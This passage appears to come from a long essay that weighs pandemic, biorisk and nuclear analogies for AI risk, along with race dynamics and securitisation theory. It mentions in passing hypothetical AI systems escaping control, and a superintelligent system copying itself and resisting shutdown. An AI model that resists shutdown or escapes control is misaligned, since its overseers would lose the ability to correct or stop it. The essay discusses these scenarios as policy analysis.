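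Health authorities had learned some lessons from SARS, a related virus that spread far less widely, but these didn't carry over well to Covid, which people could pass on without symptoms. More advanced AI may likewise differ from earlier systems in ways that make the old precautions ineffective. Experts had also warned of a coronavirus outbreak for years, and Western governments had at least another month's notice while the disease spread in China. Most did not use that month to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity, though these were cheap measures against a danger that everybody recognised. Krakovna thought this failure was a bad sign for AI, where the danger is harder to picture.

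Agreement also came late, and people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu" in March 2020. Anyone who wanted to act in time had to do so before there was a consensus and risk looking hysterical, while those who dismissed the danger sounded prudent. The same could happen with AI if people keep responding to each advance by saying it isn't real AI. Krakovna, who labelled the post "fairly speculative", concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions became more competent first.

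The pandemic comparison is based on how governments behave, which makes it stronger than one based on a likeness between software and a virus. If ministers were slow to act in 2020 because they feared overreacting, the same fear could slow them again, even if the danger is of a different kind.

Countries differed a great deal, however. Taiwan had far fewer deaths per head than most of Europe, so late action is not inevitable. Whether one country's caution would also help with AI depends on how the harm would spread. A careful country could partly protect its people from Covid by closing its borders, but it might have no such protection against a dangerous AI system built elsewhere. One commenter on the post imagined several companies with similar technology shortly before the decisive moment, some as cautious as New Zealand had been and others without the political will to slow down. If one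 careless company is enough to cause a disaster, the other companies' caution won't prevent it.

### Which part of the pandemic to compare

Another commenter thought that Covid looked more like a fast takeoff. The virus appeared suddenly and changed the world within weeks, whereas in a slow takeoff AI would do a lot of important economic work for years beforehand. AI's effects would be as obvious as those of cars, but it took months of careful data analysis to establish that Covid was worse than seasonal flu.

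A third reader, who summarised the post for an AI alignment newsletter, pointed out that most institutions acted within about two months, between mid-January and mid-March 2020. That was too slow for Covid, but it would be fast enough for AI if there were several years to make the relevant decisions. He also thought the aims differed, because AI researchers hope to learn from the failures of weak systems and so prevent dangerous ones from ever being used, while a government facing a new virus can only limit the damage. However, he conceded that a crisis makes governments decide faster, and that AI might never produce one.

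Krakovna answered that the response during 2020 was the right parallel for a takeoff lasting months. For a slow takeoff, she said, the right parallel was how ready governments were before 2020. They had years to prepare, several smaller epidemics to learn from and plenty of expert advice, yet many still ran short of masks. She also disputed the claim that pandemics can't be prevented, arguing that governments could reduce people's contact with wild animals and make laboratories safer.

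I think this answer works, because the two months of reaction time no longer matter if the failure happened over the preceding decade. The point about visibility still stands. Krakovna expected people to disagree about what they saw. If every home had a household robot, some owners would take the risk from AI more seriously, and others would say that their robot had shown no interest in taking over the world. She also granted that epidemics don't become steadily more severe the way AI systems become more capable, and she was not very confident in the analogy overall.

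The pandemic comparison still has two difficulties. First, governments can prepare for an epidemic that never comes, as the United States did with swine flu in 1976, so it is easier to say in hindsight that they should have bought more masks. Second, the better supported version of the argument is also duller, because most people vividly remember March 2020 but have no memory of the stockpiling decisions of the 2010s.

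In a later comment, after the Omicron variant had spread, Krakovna still endorsed the analogy and gave more examples of government failures. Britain delayed its lockdown against the Alpha variant partly because politicians did not want to cancel Christmas. Canada and Britain banned travel to keep Omicron out when it was already spreading at home. But she thought governments had generally responded faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which suggested that practice helps, at least with familiar warning signs. A limited AI disaster might therefore improve the response to later ones, but this does not show that disasters lead to lasting prevention.

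A later forum post, *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, draws a milder lesson from the whole pandemic: humanity usually muddles through, so people should expect neither the best outcome nor the worst. The post also predicts that misinformation and party politics will overwhelm the subject once AI affects everyday politics. A commenter replied that the middling outcome might be fatal. That seems right to me, because nobody would be in a position to try again after a poor response to a permanent loss of control, as people were after a poor response to Covid killed millions.

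### A thousandfold in a month

In defending her analogy, Krakovna also said that people are bad at reacting to exponential trends. This argument is separate from the one about institutions and requires some arithmetic.

Suppose that 100 people in a city have a disease and that the number doubles every three days, as confirmed cases did in several Western countries for part of March 2020. A month of 30 days contains ten doublings, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so 102,400 people have the disease at the end of it. In general, if there are N₀ cases at the start and they double every *d* days, the number after *t* days is

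N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d).

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to treat exponential growth as if it added the same amount in each period. Someone with the bias who sees 100 cases become 200 in three days expects another 100 every three days.

| Day | Cases if they double | Cases on a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 |
| 15 | 3,200 | 600 |
| 30 | 102,400 | 1,100 |

The straight-line forecast is fine on day 3 but too low by a factor of 93 by day 30. On day 15, the true number is five times the forecast, but the outbreak is still only about 3% of its day-30 size, so a mayor could easily decide to wait for better data. In a week of waiting, the number of cases grows about fivefold. *What Covid-19 has taught us about exponential change*, from Oxford's Saïd Business School, adds that leaders who misjudge such growth tend to act too late and then overshoot.

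According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser compared talk of an AI "bubble" in September 2025 with early 2020, when politicians and journalists failed to grasp what was coming long after the trend had made it obvious. He works for a company that benefits if people expect rapid progress, but his claim can be checked.

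### What grows in AI

The argument applies to AI only if something important in AI doubles at a fairly steady rate. Scores on most tests can't keep doubling, because they stop at 100%. Spending and computing power can double many times, but they are inputs to AI rather than outputs.

The best-known candidate is the "time horizon" devised by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a chosen success rate, usually 50%. METR timed human experts on 170 tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI systems (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). One task, speeding up a particular Python program, takes a specialist about eight hours. METR found that time horizons had been doubling every seven months, perhaps faster recently. In January 2026, METR's David Rein said on the AXRP podcast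 that an exponential curve fitted roughly five years of data very well (*47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*).

So AI has a quantity that grows as cases do early in an epidemic, but at a very different speed. The table also includes a doubling time of four months, the faster end of a range that has circulated in 2026.

| | Covid, doubling every 3 days | AI time horizon, doubling every 7 months | AI time horizon, doubling every 4 months |
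|---|---|---|---|
| Time to grow a thousandfold | 30 days | 5 years 10 months | 3 years 4 months |
| Growth during one week's delay | fivefold | 2% | 4% |
| Delay that allows fivefold growth | 1 week | 16 months | 9 months |

On this measure, delaying a decision about AI by about a year is as serious as delaying one about Covid by a week was. That supports the commenter who expected governments to have more time with AI. But governments take longer to pass laws than to issue emergency orders. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, from April 2021 to August 2024. Anything that doubles every seven months grows about fiftyfold in that time.

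The measure has well-known weaknesses. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people treat it as a critical indicator of AI progress, although critics object that the tasks are unrealistic. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading systems of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could improve its result by training on similar material, even unintentionally. These are good reasons to distrust any single point on the curve, but weaker reasons to doubt that growth has been rapid, because the trend covers several years and many systems.

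I think a more serious problem is that nobody knows how many deaths to expect, if any, when the time horizon of AI systems goes from eight hours to sixteen. Covid case numbers can be used to forecast deaths because they count sick people, and a roughly known share of sick people die. A time horizon measures what AI systems can do. It is even less useful for predicting the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because citizens' influence over their government has no doubling time.

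The causes of growth differ too. Infections multiply because each one produces more. Time horizons have grown as companies spent more on chips, data and research, and they could in principle stop growing if the money ran out. Their growth would be more like an infection's if AI did more of the work of improving AI, and that prospect is why Christiano thinks the danger is near. Epidemics also slow once people keep apart or become immune. An exponential trend shows that waiting can be very harmful, but not where the growth will stop.

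### Matt Shumer's essay

Tens of millions of people may have come across the growth argument through Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, a small company that makes an AI writing tool. On 10 February 2026 he posted an essay on X, and Fortune published a shorter version the next day as *Something big is happening in AI* (2026). He asked readers to think back to February 2020, three weeks before the whole world changed, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone who stockpiled toilet paper seemed odd. Shumer thought that people were now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something "much, much bigger than Covid".

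His evidence came largely from his own work. He said he could describe an app to an AI system in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and return to find the app finished, usually without mistakes. He wrote that the same would soon happen in law, finance, medicine and accounting, and that the people building the systems expected it within one to five years. He quoted a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in that time. The full version, *Something Big Is Happening*, also cites METR's estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months.

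Nearly all of this is about jobs, and the Fortune version doesn't discuss mass death or loss of control. Shumer told readers to pay $20 a month for a good AI system, practise with it for an hour a day, build up savings and rethink what they tell their children to study. The pandemic comparison added urgency, but his advice didn't follow from it, since people keep away from a virus and he wanted them to use AI as much as possible.

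Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* gave an early count of 33 million views for the essay. The column *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) put the figure at 73 million two days after publication, but noted that X's numbers are not always reliable. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen. Many of those people can't have read 5,000 words, and the count doesn't measure what readers came to believe or whether they wanted governments to act.

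Joe Buccino, a retired US Army colonel, objected to the comparison in RealClearWorld. He argued that Shumer's story depends on almost nobody having talked about Covid before it upended society, whereas everyone is talking about AI and there are bestselling books about the danger. Buccino also complained that Shumer named no harm beyond lost jobs. A pandemic kills by spreading through a population, but warnings about AI often don't explain how the disaster would happen.

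The second complaint is fair. The first refutes any claim that people are silent about AI, but people can talk about something constantly and still underestimate it. In early March 2020 Covid was all over the news, and many people still called it flu. Likewise, the volume of talk about AI isn't evidence of whether people have understood how fast it is improving.

Pedro Pavón raised a better disanalogy in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*. Covid was fast and biological, and it spread regardless of human institutions, whereas AI reaches people through markets, regulation, purchasing decisions and liability rules. A hospital's procurement department, for example, has to approve an AI system before the hospital can use it. This is a strong objection to the idea that all office work could change in three weeks, but a weaker one to a warning about loss of control, since a system that a company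 runs on its own computers could cause trouble before any hospital has bought it. And where harm builds up through ordinary purchases, as in the tax scenario, it spreads through markets.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the essay "weaponized hype" in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*. Shumer had cited METR's results without mentioning that they were based on a 50% success rate and covered only coding, and he offered no data on how often the finished apps contained errors. AI systems have improved considerably since February, so Marcus's complaint about what they could do then is out of date. His complaint about the measure still holds, because a system that succeeds half the time at a five-hour task isn't yet a replacement for someone who nearly always succeeds.

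Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, who work on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, were more worried about the opening. In their reply to Shumer, *Something big is happening in AI, but…* (2026), they argued that mentioning a disease that killed millions is bound to frighten people. Shumer later said he hadn't meant to scare anyone. Chilson and Frazier also thought he was inviting the kind of panicked, protective behaviour that had been a poor response even to a real pandemic, and they wrote that fear was already putting legislators under pressure to restrict AI. If they are right about the pressure, fear does reach governments. But their column offers no evidence that the Covid comparison caused that fear, rather than existing worries about jobs.

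### Whether biological risk is a poor analogy

People compare AI not only with Covid but also with engineered pathogens and laboratory accidents. David Manheim, who has worked on both biological and AI risks, argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* that the differences outweigh the similarities.

He starts with the attack surface, a computer security term for the places where an attacker could get in. For a pathogen, this is its host's body. Human bodies hardly change and have evolved defences, and doctors study them intensively. AI could do damage through people's bodies too, but also through computer networks, power grids, financial markets, courts and elections. Most of these were not designed to withstand such an attack.

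Countermeasures are also far more advanced in biology. Health systems spend trillions of dollars a year, and governments can redirect some of that money during an outbreak. Laboratories have reduced their accident rates over decades, and a treaty bans biological weapons. When Manheim wrote, soon after the EU adopted its AI Act, he estimated that no more than a few thousand people worked on managing AI risks, with perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Doctors know which diseases they must report and to whom, but AI companies then had no comparable duty and no office to report to. EU law now requires the makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Manheim adds that virologists have a personal reason to follow safety rules, since a careless one may catch the disease, while many AI researchers regard the dangers as absurd or theoretical and oppose the rules.

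Some readers thought Manheim made biology sound too tidy. Pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems, and one commenter doubted that any immunologist would call immunology well understood. Finding out whether a new vaccine might trigger an autoimmune reaction, for example, requires testing. Manheim replied that biologists at least have established tests. With AI, people can't verify that a system is safe without deploying it, and even deployment doesn't show how someone might misuse it later.

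Nearly all of these differences make AI look harder to manage than disease. They are therefore strong objections to copying biosafety rules, but they don't count against ranking AI alongside pandemics. If two threats are equally likely and equally severe, a health ministry has more reason to work on the one it has fewer defences against. Manheim's post doesn't try to establish that AI and pandemics meet those conditions.

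Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objected to the post's title and to the way it weighed similarities against differences, as if two things had a general level of likeness. He asked whether he and Manheim were more alike than different, a question that can't be answered without knowing the purpose of the comparison. They are nearly identical to someone studying the human heart, but may have little in common to someone recommending films. Likewise, a difference between two things may or may not invalidate a particular point someone makes by comparing them.

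Byrnes feared that people would use Manheim's post to dismiss arguments he considered sound. In his example, an advocate could point out that society is happy for millions of hobbyists to invent programming languages, but not to invent viruses or new ways of enriching uranium, and then explain why AI belongs with the viruses. Linking to Manheim's post would not rebut this analogy, because it requires only that a few careless people could use the technology to hurt many others, and the difference between attacking bodies and attacking networks doesn't affect that.

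Manheim agreed that careful reasoners can separate the similarities from the differences, but said people in practice don't. In the discussions he had seen, speakers either spelled out the relevant differences or used bad analogies, and he wanted them to stop taking rhetorical shortcuts with the public. He was willing to soften the title to say the analogy is *often* unhelpful. By the end he accepted the claim that AI is concerning because its progress is exponential and Covid showed the need to intervene early. He still rejected the claims that AI poses uncontrollable risks "like pathogens do" and that governments should regulate it as they regulate pathogens.

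Byrnes is right about the logic, and I don't think Manheim gave him a reason to doubt it. They still disagree about how audiences behave, which experiments can test. A sound comparison needs as much detail as the sentence they could both accept, which names the shared feature (growth) and the conclusion (early action). Even then, a listener who remembers Covid may take "early" to mean this week, when METR's figures suggest this year.

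### Lockdowns and distrust

In 2020, a commenter on Krakovna's post predicted that AI risk would become a partisan issue, as Covid had. By autumn 2026, some American conservatives were using the pandemic comparison as a reason to distrust warnings about AI.

In *The AI Pandemic* (2025), Jim Towey, the founder of the charity Aging with Dignity, was alarmed by the spread of AI but also saw "the same hype, faux urgency" that he remembered from Covid. More such columns followed in September 2026, after a young researcher who had worked at Anthropic warned on social media that AI might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. With congressional elections less than two months away, Gary Bauer asked in The Patriot Post's *AI Panic & COVID* (2026) whether the panic was "this election year's COVID". Strom (2026), in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up Into One Package*, suggested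 that someone had planned the alarm in advance, but admitted there was no direct proof. Hanson (2026), in *AI and the Same Old Politicized Hysteria*, placed it in a series of political scares.

Not all of these writers deny that AI is dangerous. Bauer accepted that Covid was a serious disease and that AI carries real dangers, and he favoured being as careful as possible. But he complained that Democrats had used Covid as an excuse to shut down the economy and change election rules, and were now using AI in the same way.

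*AI Is COVID 2.0* (2026), J.B. Shurk's article for the conservative magazine American Thinker, connects the pandemic comparison to civil liberties. In the subtitle, he asks Americans to keep the Bill of Rights "this time around". In Shurk's account, what began as a once-in-a-lifetime pandemic turned into mass surveillance, censorship and government control of people's behavior. When he objected in 2020, even self-described libertarians told him the emergency was too serious to question the authorities, but he thinks emergencies are exactly when constitutional rights matter.

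Gentner's theory makes sense of this. Krakovna and Shurk both draw on the pandemic, but they carry over different relations from it. In Krakovna's version, a disease threatens people and governments respond too late, while in Shurk's, governments threaten people and use the disease as an excuse. A campaigner who says "like Covid" to someone who sees the pandemic as Shurk does may therefore strengthen that person's opposition to AI rules by reminding them of something they lived through.

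Roger Bate gives the most careful version of this distrust in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, an article for the Brownstone Institute, which has campaigned against Covid restrictions. Before the pandemic he expected fears of AI to fade as fears of railways and bicycles had. He now argues roughly as follows:

1. During Covid, governments faced great uncertainty and chose the most sweeping measures, which they justified with worst-case models.
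2. They treated dissent as immoral, rarely admitted mistakes, and let emergency measures harden into long-term policy.
3. Anyone who wants to slow or stop dangerous AI has to rely on governments and international bodies, because only they have the power.
4. Fear of AI could therefore lead to permanent emergency rule over computing, research and information, which might be harder to undo than the technology.

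Bate wants people to examine the proposed remedy as closely as the danger, which seems hard to object to. He does not conclude that AI is harmless.

The second step is the weakest. Bate doesn't list the powers that survived, and the most intrusive ones have mostly ended. Western governments had lifted their stay-at-home orders and nearly all their mask and vaccine rules by 2023. The surveillance powers that the US government took after the September 2001 attacks would be a better example of emergency measures that lasted. The remedies are also only loosely alike. Lockdowns confined almost everybody, but a limit on the largest training runs would directly restrict very few people if, as Shumer wrote, a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies are shaping AI. Bate's worry applies better to the power that such a limit would still give officials over a technology everyone uses, which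 they might well exercise in secret.

Krakovna and Bate can both be right. Saïd Business School describes leaders who act too late and then overshoot, which fits both of their complaints. Masks and tests bought in 2015 would have cost little and confined nobody, and better preparation might have made some of the later restrictions unnecessary. An advocate who mentions Covid could make that argument openly, and say which powers she wants governments to have and when those powers should expire. Suspicious listeners would then at least have something to check.

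These columns don't show how common the reaction is. They come from one side of American politics, most appeared around an election, and the columnists write for readers who already agree with them. Surveys during the pandemic found that Republicans generally considered Covid less of a threat than Democrats did. That makes a partisan response to the comparison plausible, but it is only indirect evidence of how people respond to a sentence about AI.

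In a suitable survey, researchers would first ask people whether Covid restrictions went too far. Some weeks later, they would give half the respondents a warning about AI that mentions Covid and the other half the same warning without the mention, then ask everyone whether they support rules for AI companies. The researchers would have to analyze people who approved of the restrictions separately from those who resented them. If mentioning Covid raised support for rules by eight points in the first group and lowered it by eight in the second, and the groups were the same size, the average effect would be zero. Looking only at the average would then wrongly suggest that mentioning Covid makes no difference.

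## The nuclear and military comparisons

Few people think governments exaggerated how terrible a nuclear war would be, so comparing AI to nuclear weapons avoids much of the distrust that Covid left behind. The drawback is that nuclear weapons belong to particular countries, so the comparison can lead people to support opposite policies. Some may conclude that everyone should fear AI, and others that their own country should build it first.

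### Nuclear weapons and AI, feature by feature

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, lists ten features that nuclear weapons and AI share and ten that only AI has. Both technologies could cause a catastrophe, have military uses and have led to arms races, but Klyman and Piliero think the differences matter more. The table covers four features they discuss and adds the speed of the damage.

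| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated harm | Two destroyed cities | No mass deaths so far |
| Who owns the technology | A few states | Mostly private companies |
| Civilian use | Power stations, which need not produce bomb material | The same system can do useful and harmful work |
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, though a finished model is easy to copy |
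| Speed of the damage | Minutes to hours for the blast and fires | Sudden, or building up over years |

A commentary in Fortune (2023), published just over five weeks after the CAIS statement, objected to the comparison because nuclear weapons probably killed more than 200,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while the harms that AI already causes are serious but "hardly cataclysmic". Past deaths are evidence of a danger, but a danger can exist without them. Nuclear weapons had killed nobody in 1939, when Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that somebody might build one, and the warning was sound. The physicists behind the letter did have an advantage over today's AI researchers, because they had measured the energy that a splitting uranium atom releases, whereas nobody can calculate the chance that an AI system will escape control.

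Who owns a technology affects who can stop its development. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. A president who wants fewer warheads can order his own staff to build fewer, but to slow AI he has to restrain companies that profit from developing it quickly. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, the historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026) similarly points out that a handful of states tightly controlled the development of nuclear weapons, while AI companies compete for profit as the United States and China compete for power.

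Klyman and Piliero see a hard line between civilian and military nuclear work. A power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and the United States has agreements on this basis with nearly 50 countries. AI has no such line, since a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. But they draw the nuclear line rather too sharply. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, which is why diplomats spent two decades arguing about Iran's centrifuges.

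The nuclear comparison works best for scarce inputs. Building an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised chips, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. A trained model can also leak as a computer file, which has no nuclear equivalent. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that models cost little to spread once somebody releases their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Chips therefore give governments a lot of leverage before a model is trained, but much less afterwards.

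According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, a nuclear weapon is a tool, while a superintelligent system could improve and copy itself and resist being shut down. If so, AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but theories about how states use weapons would be less useful for understanding it, because they rest on the assumption that states control their weapons.

Most of these differences affect what governments should do about AI rather than how much they should care. Hatz found that much of the literature uses the nuclear analogy for purposes that don't require a close likeness, such as learning from failed treaties or making radical proposals acceptable to discuss. For a slow-building risk, the most important difference is the speed of the damage. A missile from Russia would reach the United States in about half an hour, and everyone would know the war had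 started.

### Nuclear winter instead of nuclear war

Nuclear weapons could also do slower damage through nuclear winter, the cold, dark period that might follow a nuclear war. Soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight, and harvests would fail in countries far from the fighting. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, the cooling would begin within weeks and be deepest two to three years after the war. The Rutgers Climate and Energy Institute's *Willful Ignorance of the Global Impact of Nuclear War* estimates that even a smaller conflict could leave one to two billion people facing starvation. Scientists disagree about this, partly because nobody knows how much smoke a burning modern city would send up. The title of the Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* reflects that disagreement.

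In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argued that nuclear winter is a better comparison for AI than nuclear attack. They argued that people who equate AI with a nuclear attack rely on an early Cold War picture and ignore what scientists later learned about nuclear danger. AI already disrupts connected systems. Disinformation spreads distrust, social media algorithms increase polarisation, and synthetic media weaken people's shared sense of what is real. These effects can set off others in ways that are hard to predict, as soot from a nuclear war would. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack also feared that the comparison with nuclear attack would bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

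Nuclear winter is a good comparison for failures that spread. Soot would drift beyond the country attacked, so the country that launched the missiles could starve along with everybody else. The famine could happen without anyone intending it, just as the harm in Kulveit and colleagues' scenarios does not require any AI system to plot. A listener who pictures nuclear winter will probably look for links between systems instead of waiting for a single sudden disaster.

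The nuclear winter comparison fits slow-building harm less well. A nuclear winter starts with a sudden, obvious cause and the slow damage follows, whereas in Kasirzadeh's accumulative story the slow damage comes first and the obvious event comes last, if at all. Governments worried about nuclear winter know they must prevent nuclear war, but no single action starts a gradual loss of influence. The soot would also clear after some years, while people might never regain control over their institutions. Kasirzadeh's comparison to greenhouse gases is closer.

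Nuclear winter also lacks the familiarity that people want from a comparison with nuclear war. Nobody has experienced one, and many listeners would need it explained before they could apply it to AI.

Dropping the all-or-nothing picture carries a further risk. In *Nuclear winter* (2026), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists asked experts whether studying limited wars, which might not trigger an irreversible winter, makes the use of nuclear weapons more likely. Similarly, if campaigners describe many degrees of damage from AI, officials may decide that some are acceptable.

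### *The Day After* and the memory of war

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear attack. About 100 million people watched it. Campaigners often cite the film as proof that a frightening story can move the public, and some would like an equivalent for AI.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) doubt that this would work. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that people engage poorly with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives, and that AI takeover is such a danger. In a footnote, they address the obvious counterexample of nuclear war, which was also a threat of extinction that had never happened. They answer that it was not remote in 1983, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions had lived through the Second World War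 and its burning cities.

This explanation is plausible for Europe and Japan but weaker for the people who watched the broadcast. The median American in 1983 was about 31, too young to remember the war, and no city on the American mainland had burned in it. Viewers were already worried, and they had more immediate reasons to be. NATO was about to station new American missiles in West Germany, and in June 1982 up to a million people had marched in New York against nuclear weapons. Pollsters who questioned Americans before and after the broadcast mostly found little change in their views on nuclear policy.

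The film may have had more influence through President Reagan, who was 72 and did remember the war. He saw the film before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of missiles. But Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 probably did much more to bring about the treaty.

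If Trippenbach and colleagues are right about memory, comparing AI to nuclear war will become less effective as fewer people remember the Second World War. Someone who was ten when it ended is now 91. Gradual loss of control would also be harder to show on film, because a government that slowly stops needing its citizens offers little to film compared with the missiles rising over Kansas farms in *The Day After*.

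### How an issue becomes a security threat

People who compare AI to weapons also ask governments to treat it differently from other policy problems. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how such requests succeed in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They called the process securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival in order to justify exceptional measures. It works roughly as follows:

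1. A speaker with some authority, such as a minister or a general, declares that something threatens the survival of something valuable. Buzan and his co-authors called the valuable thing the referent object. It is usually a state or nation, but it can be an economy, a culture or humanity.
2. The speaker argues that ordinary politics is too slow and asks for exceptional measures, such as secrecy, emergency spending or the suspension of a law.
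3. An audience whose consent matters, perhaps a parliament or the voters, accepts or rejects the claim. Until the audience accepts it, the speaker has only attempted securitisation.
4. If the audience agrees, the government can break rules that would normally bind it.

The theory explains why such claims succeed but does not cover whether they are true. A government can securitise a harmless minority and fail to securitise a deadly disease. Buzan and his co-authors generally preferred issues to stay in ordinary politics, where people can bargain and object.

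The CAIS statement completes only part of this process. Its referent object is humanity and the threat is extinction, but it calls for "a global priority" rather than any exceptional measure, so an official could fully accept it and still not know what to do next.

Securitisation is also poorly suited to slow-building risks. The speaker has to argue that it will soon be too late to act, which is hard to show when no single date matters. If people accept the claim, the result is emergency measures, but a gradual loss of influence would need rules that last for decades. Emergency measures either lapse too soon or, as Bate fears, become permanent.

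The 1998 book also argues that appeals to protect a state or nation are more durable than appeals to protect humanity, because rivalry with other groups strengthens people's sense of "we". This suggests that a warning meant to unite humanity against AI may become a warning on behalf of the nation once politicians take it up.

### A common threat or a rival's weapon

Two military messages about AI are easy to confuse. One is that AI endangers everybody, whoever builds it. The other is that a rival country may get the most powerful AI first.

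Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to restrain AI development or to race. The table shows invented payoffs, with A's first, and higher numbers are better.

| Choices | Payoffs if leaders believe the rival-threat message | Payoffs if leaders believe the common-threat message |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A races, B restrains | 5, 0 | 2, −3 |
| A restrains, B races | 0, 5 | −3, 2 |
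| Both race | 2, 2 | −2, −2 |

Leaders who believe the rival-threat message think only about power, which puts two rival countries, A and B, in a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A's payoff is 3 for holding back and 5 for racing. If B races, A's payoff is 0 for holding back and 2 for racing. A therefore races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way, so each gets 2 when both could have had 3 by holding back.

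The common-threat column starts from the same payoffs and subtracts the expected loss from a catastrophe that would take 100 points from each country. The probability of catastrophe is 3% if one country races and 4% if both do, so each country's expected loss is 3 or 4 points. A now does better to restrain if B restrains (3 rather than 2), but still to race if B races (−2 rather than −3). Restraint can therefore last only if the countries trust each other enough. If *q* is the probability that B restrains, A expects 3*q* − 3(1 − *q*) from restraint and 2*q* − 2(1 − *q*) from racing, so restraint is better when *q* is above one half.

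A common-threat message therefore has to persuade leaders that the danger is large, and they need some other reason to believe that the rival will hold back. If they thought racing alone created only a 1% chance of catastrophe, it would be worth 4 points and they would still race.

Restraint is harder when harm comes slowly. AI may bring power within a year or two, while the damage may take twenty years. If leaders give the later damage half its weight, the expected harm from racing alone falls from 3 points to 1.5. Racing alone is then worth 3.5 points, which puts A and B back in the prisoner's dilemma even though both believe the warning.

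### Race talk from 2018 to 2026

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that describing AI development as a race is risky even if no race is under way, because it could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) similarly argued that countries had less to fear from falling behind than from everyone rushing out unsafe systems because they believed they were in a race.

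The common-threat message can have the same effect. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to control it. In the table, the warning would then raise the expected gain from racing as well as the expected danger. If a leader hears "AI could overpower everyone" and thinks "then it could overpower my enemies", the gain from racing alone might rise from 5 points to 7. After subtracting 3 for the danger, racing is again better than restraint.

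There is evidence that competition has weakened caution, but less that rhetoric caused the competition. RealClearBooks' *The Oppenheimer of AI* (2026), a review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the field, reports his conclusion that scientific, commercial and political rivalry overrode people's commitments to safety. Companies would probably have competed for customers whatever metaphors politicians used. According to Hatz, scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has many uses outside war.

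In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. The original project built the first atomic bombs. Its scientists feared that Germany would build one first, but Germany never came close, and the work continued after Germany's defeat.

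The recommendation copies the urgency and funding of the 1940s project but omits that Soviet spies got into it and that the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. In a study that Hatz reviews, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that an equally secret AI project would leak at a similar rate. Rivals would stay close behind, so the leader would have very little time to make its system safe. This is an objection to the argument that a crash programme would give the leader time for safety work.

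In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones at a much lower reported cost. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in October 1957. Americans feared that they were behind the Soviet Union, not that the satellite might escape human control, so the comparison conveys only the threat from a rival.

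Sputnik did change the US government's priorities. Within a year, the United States had created NASA and passed a law to fund science education. Sputnik also helped spread the belief in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, when the United States was ahead. Comparing AI development to a race may well be the quickest way to make AI a priority for a government, but the government will then focus on building more of it.

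"Superintelligence Strategy", which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote in 2025 with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using rivalry between countries to restrain them. During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked, so neither dared to start a war. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction, and the paper adapts it as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. As Hatz explains, each country's AI infrastructure is vulnerable to attack, which could deter any country from trying to dominate the others with superintelligence. Its rivals would sabotage the attempt with cyberattacks or, if necessary, by bombing data centres.

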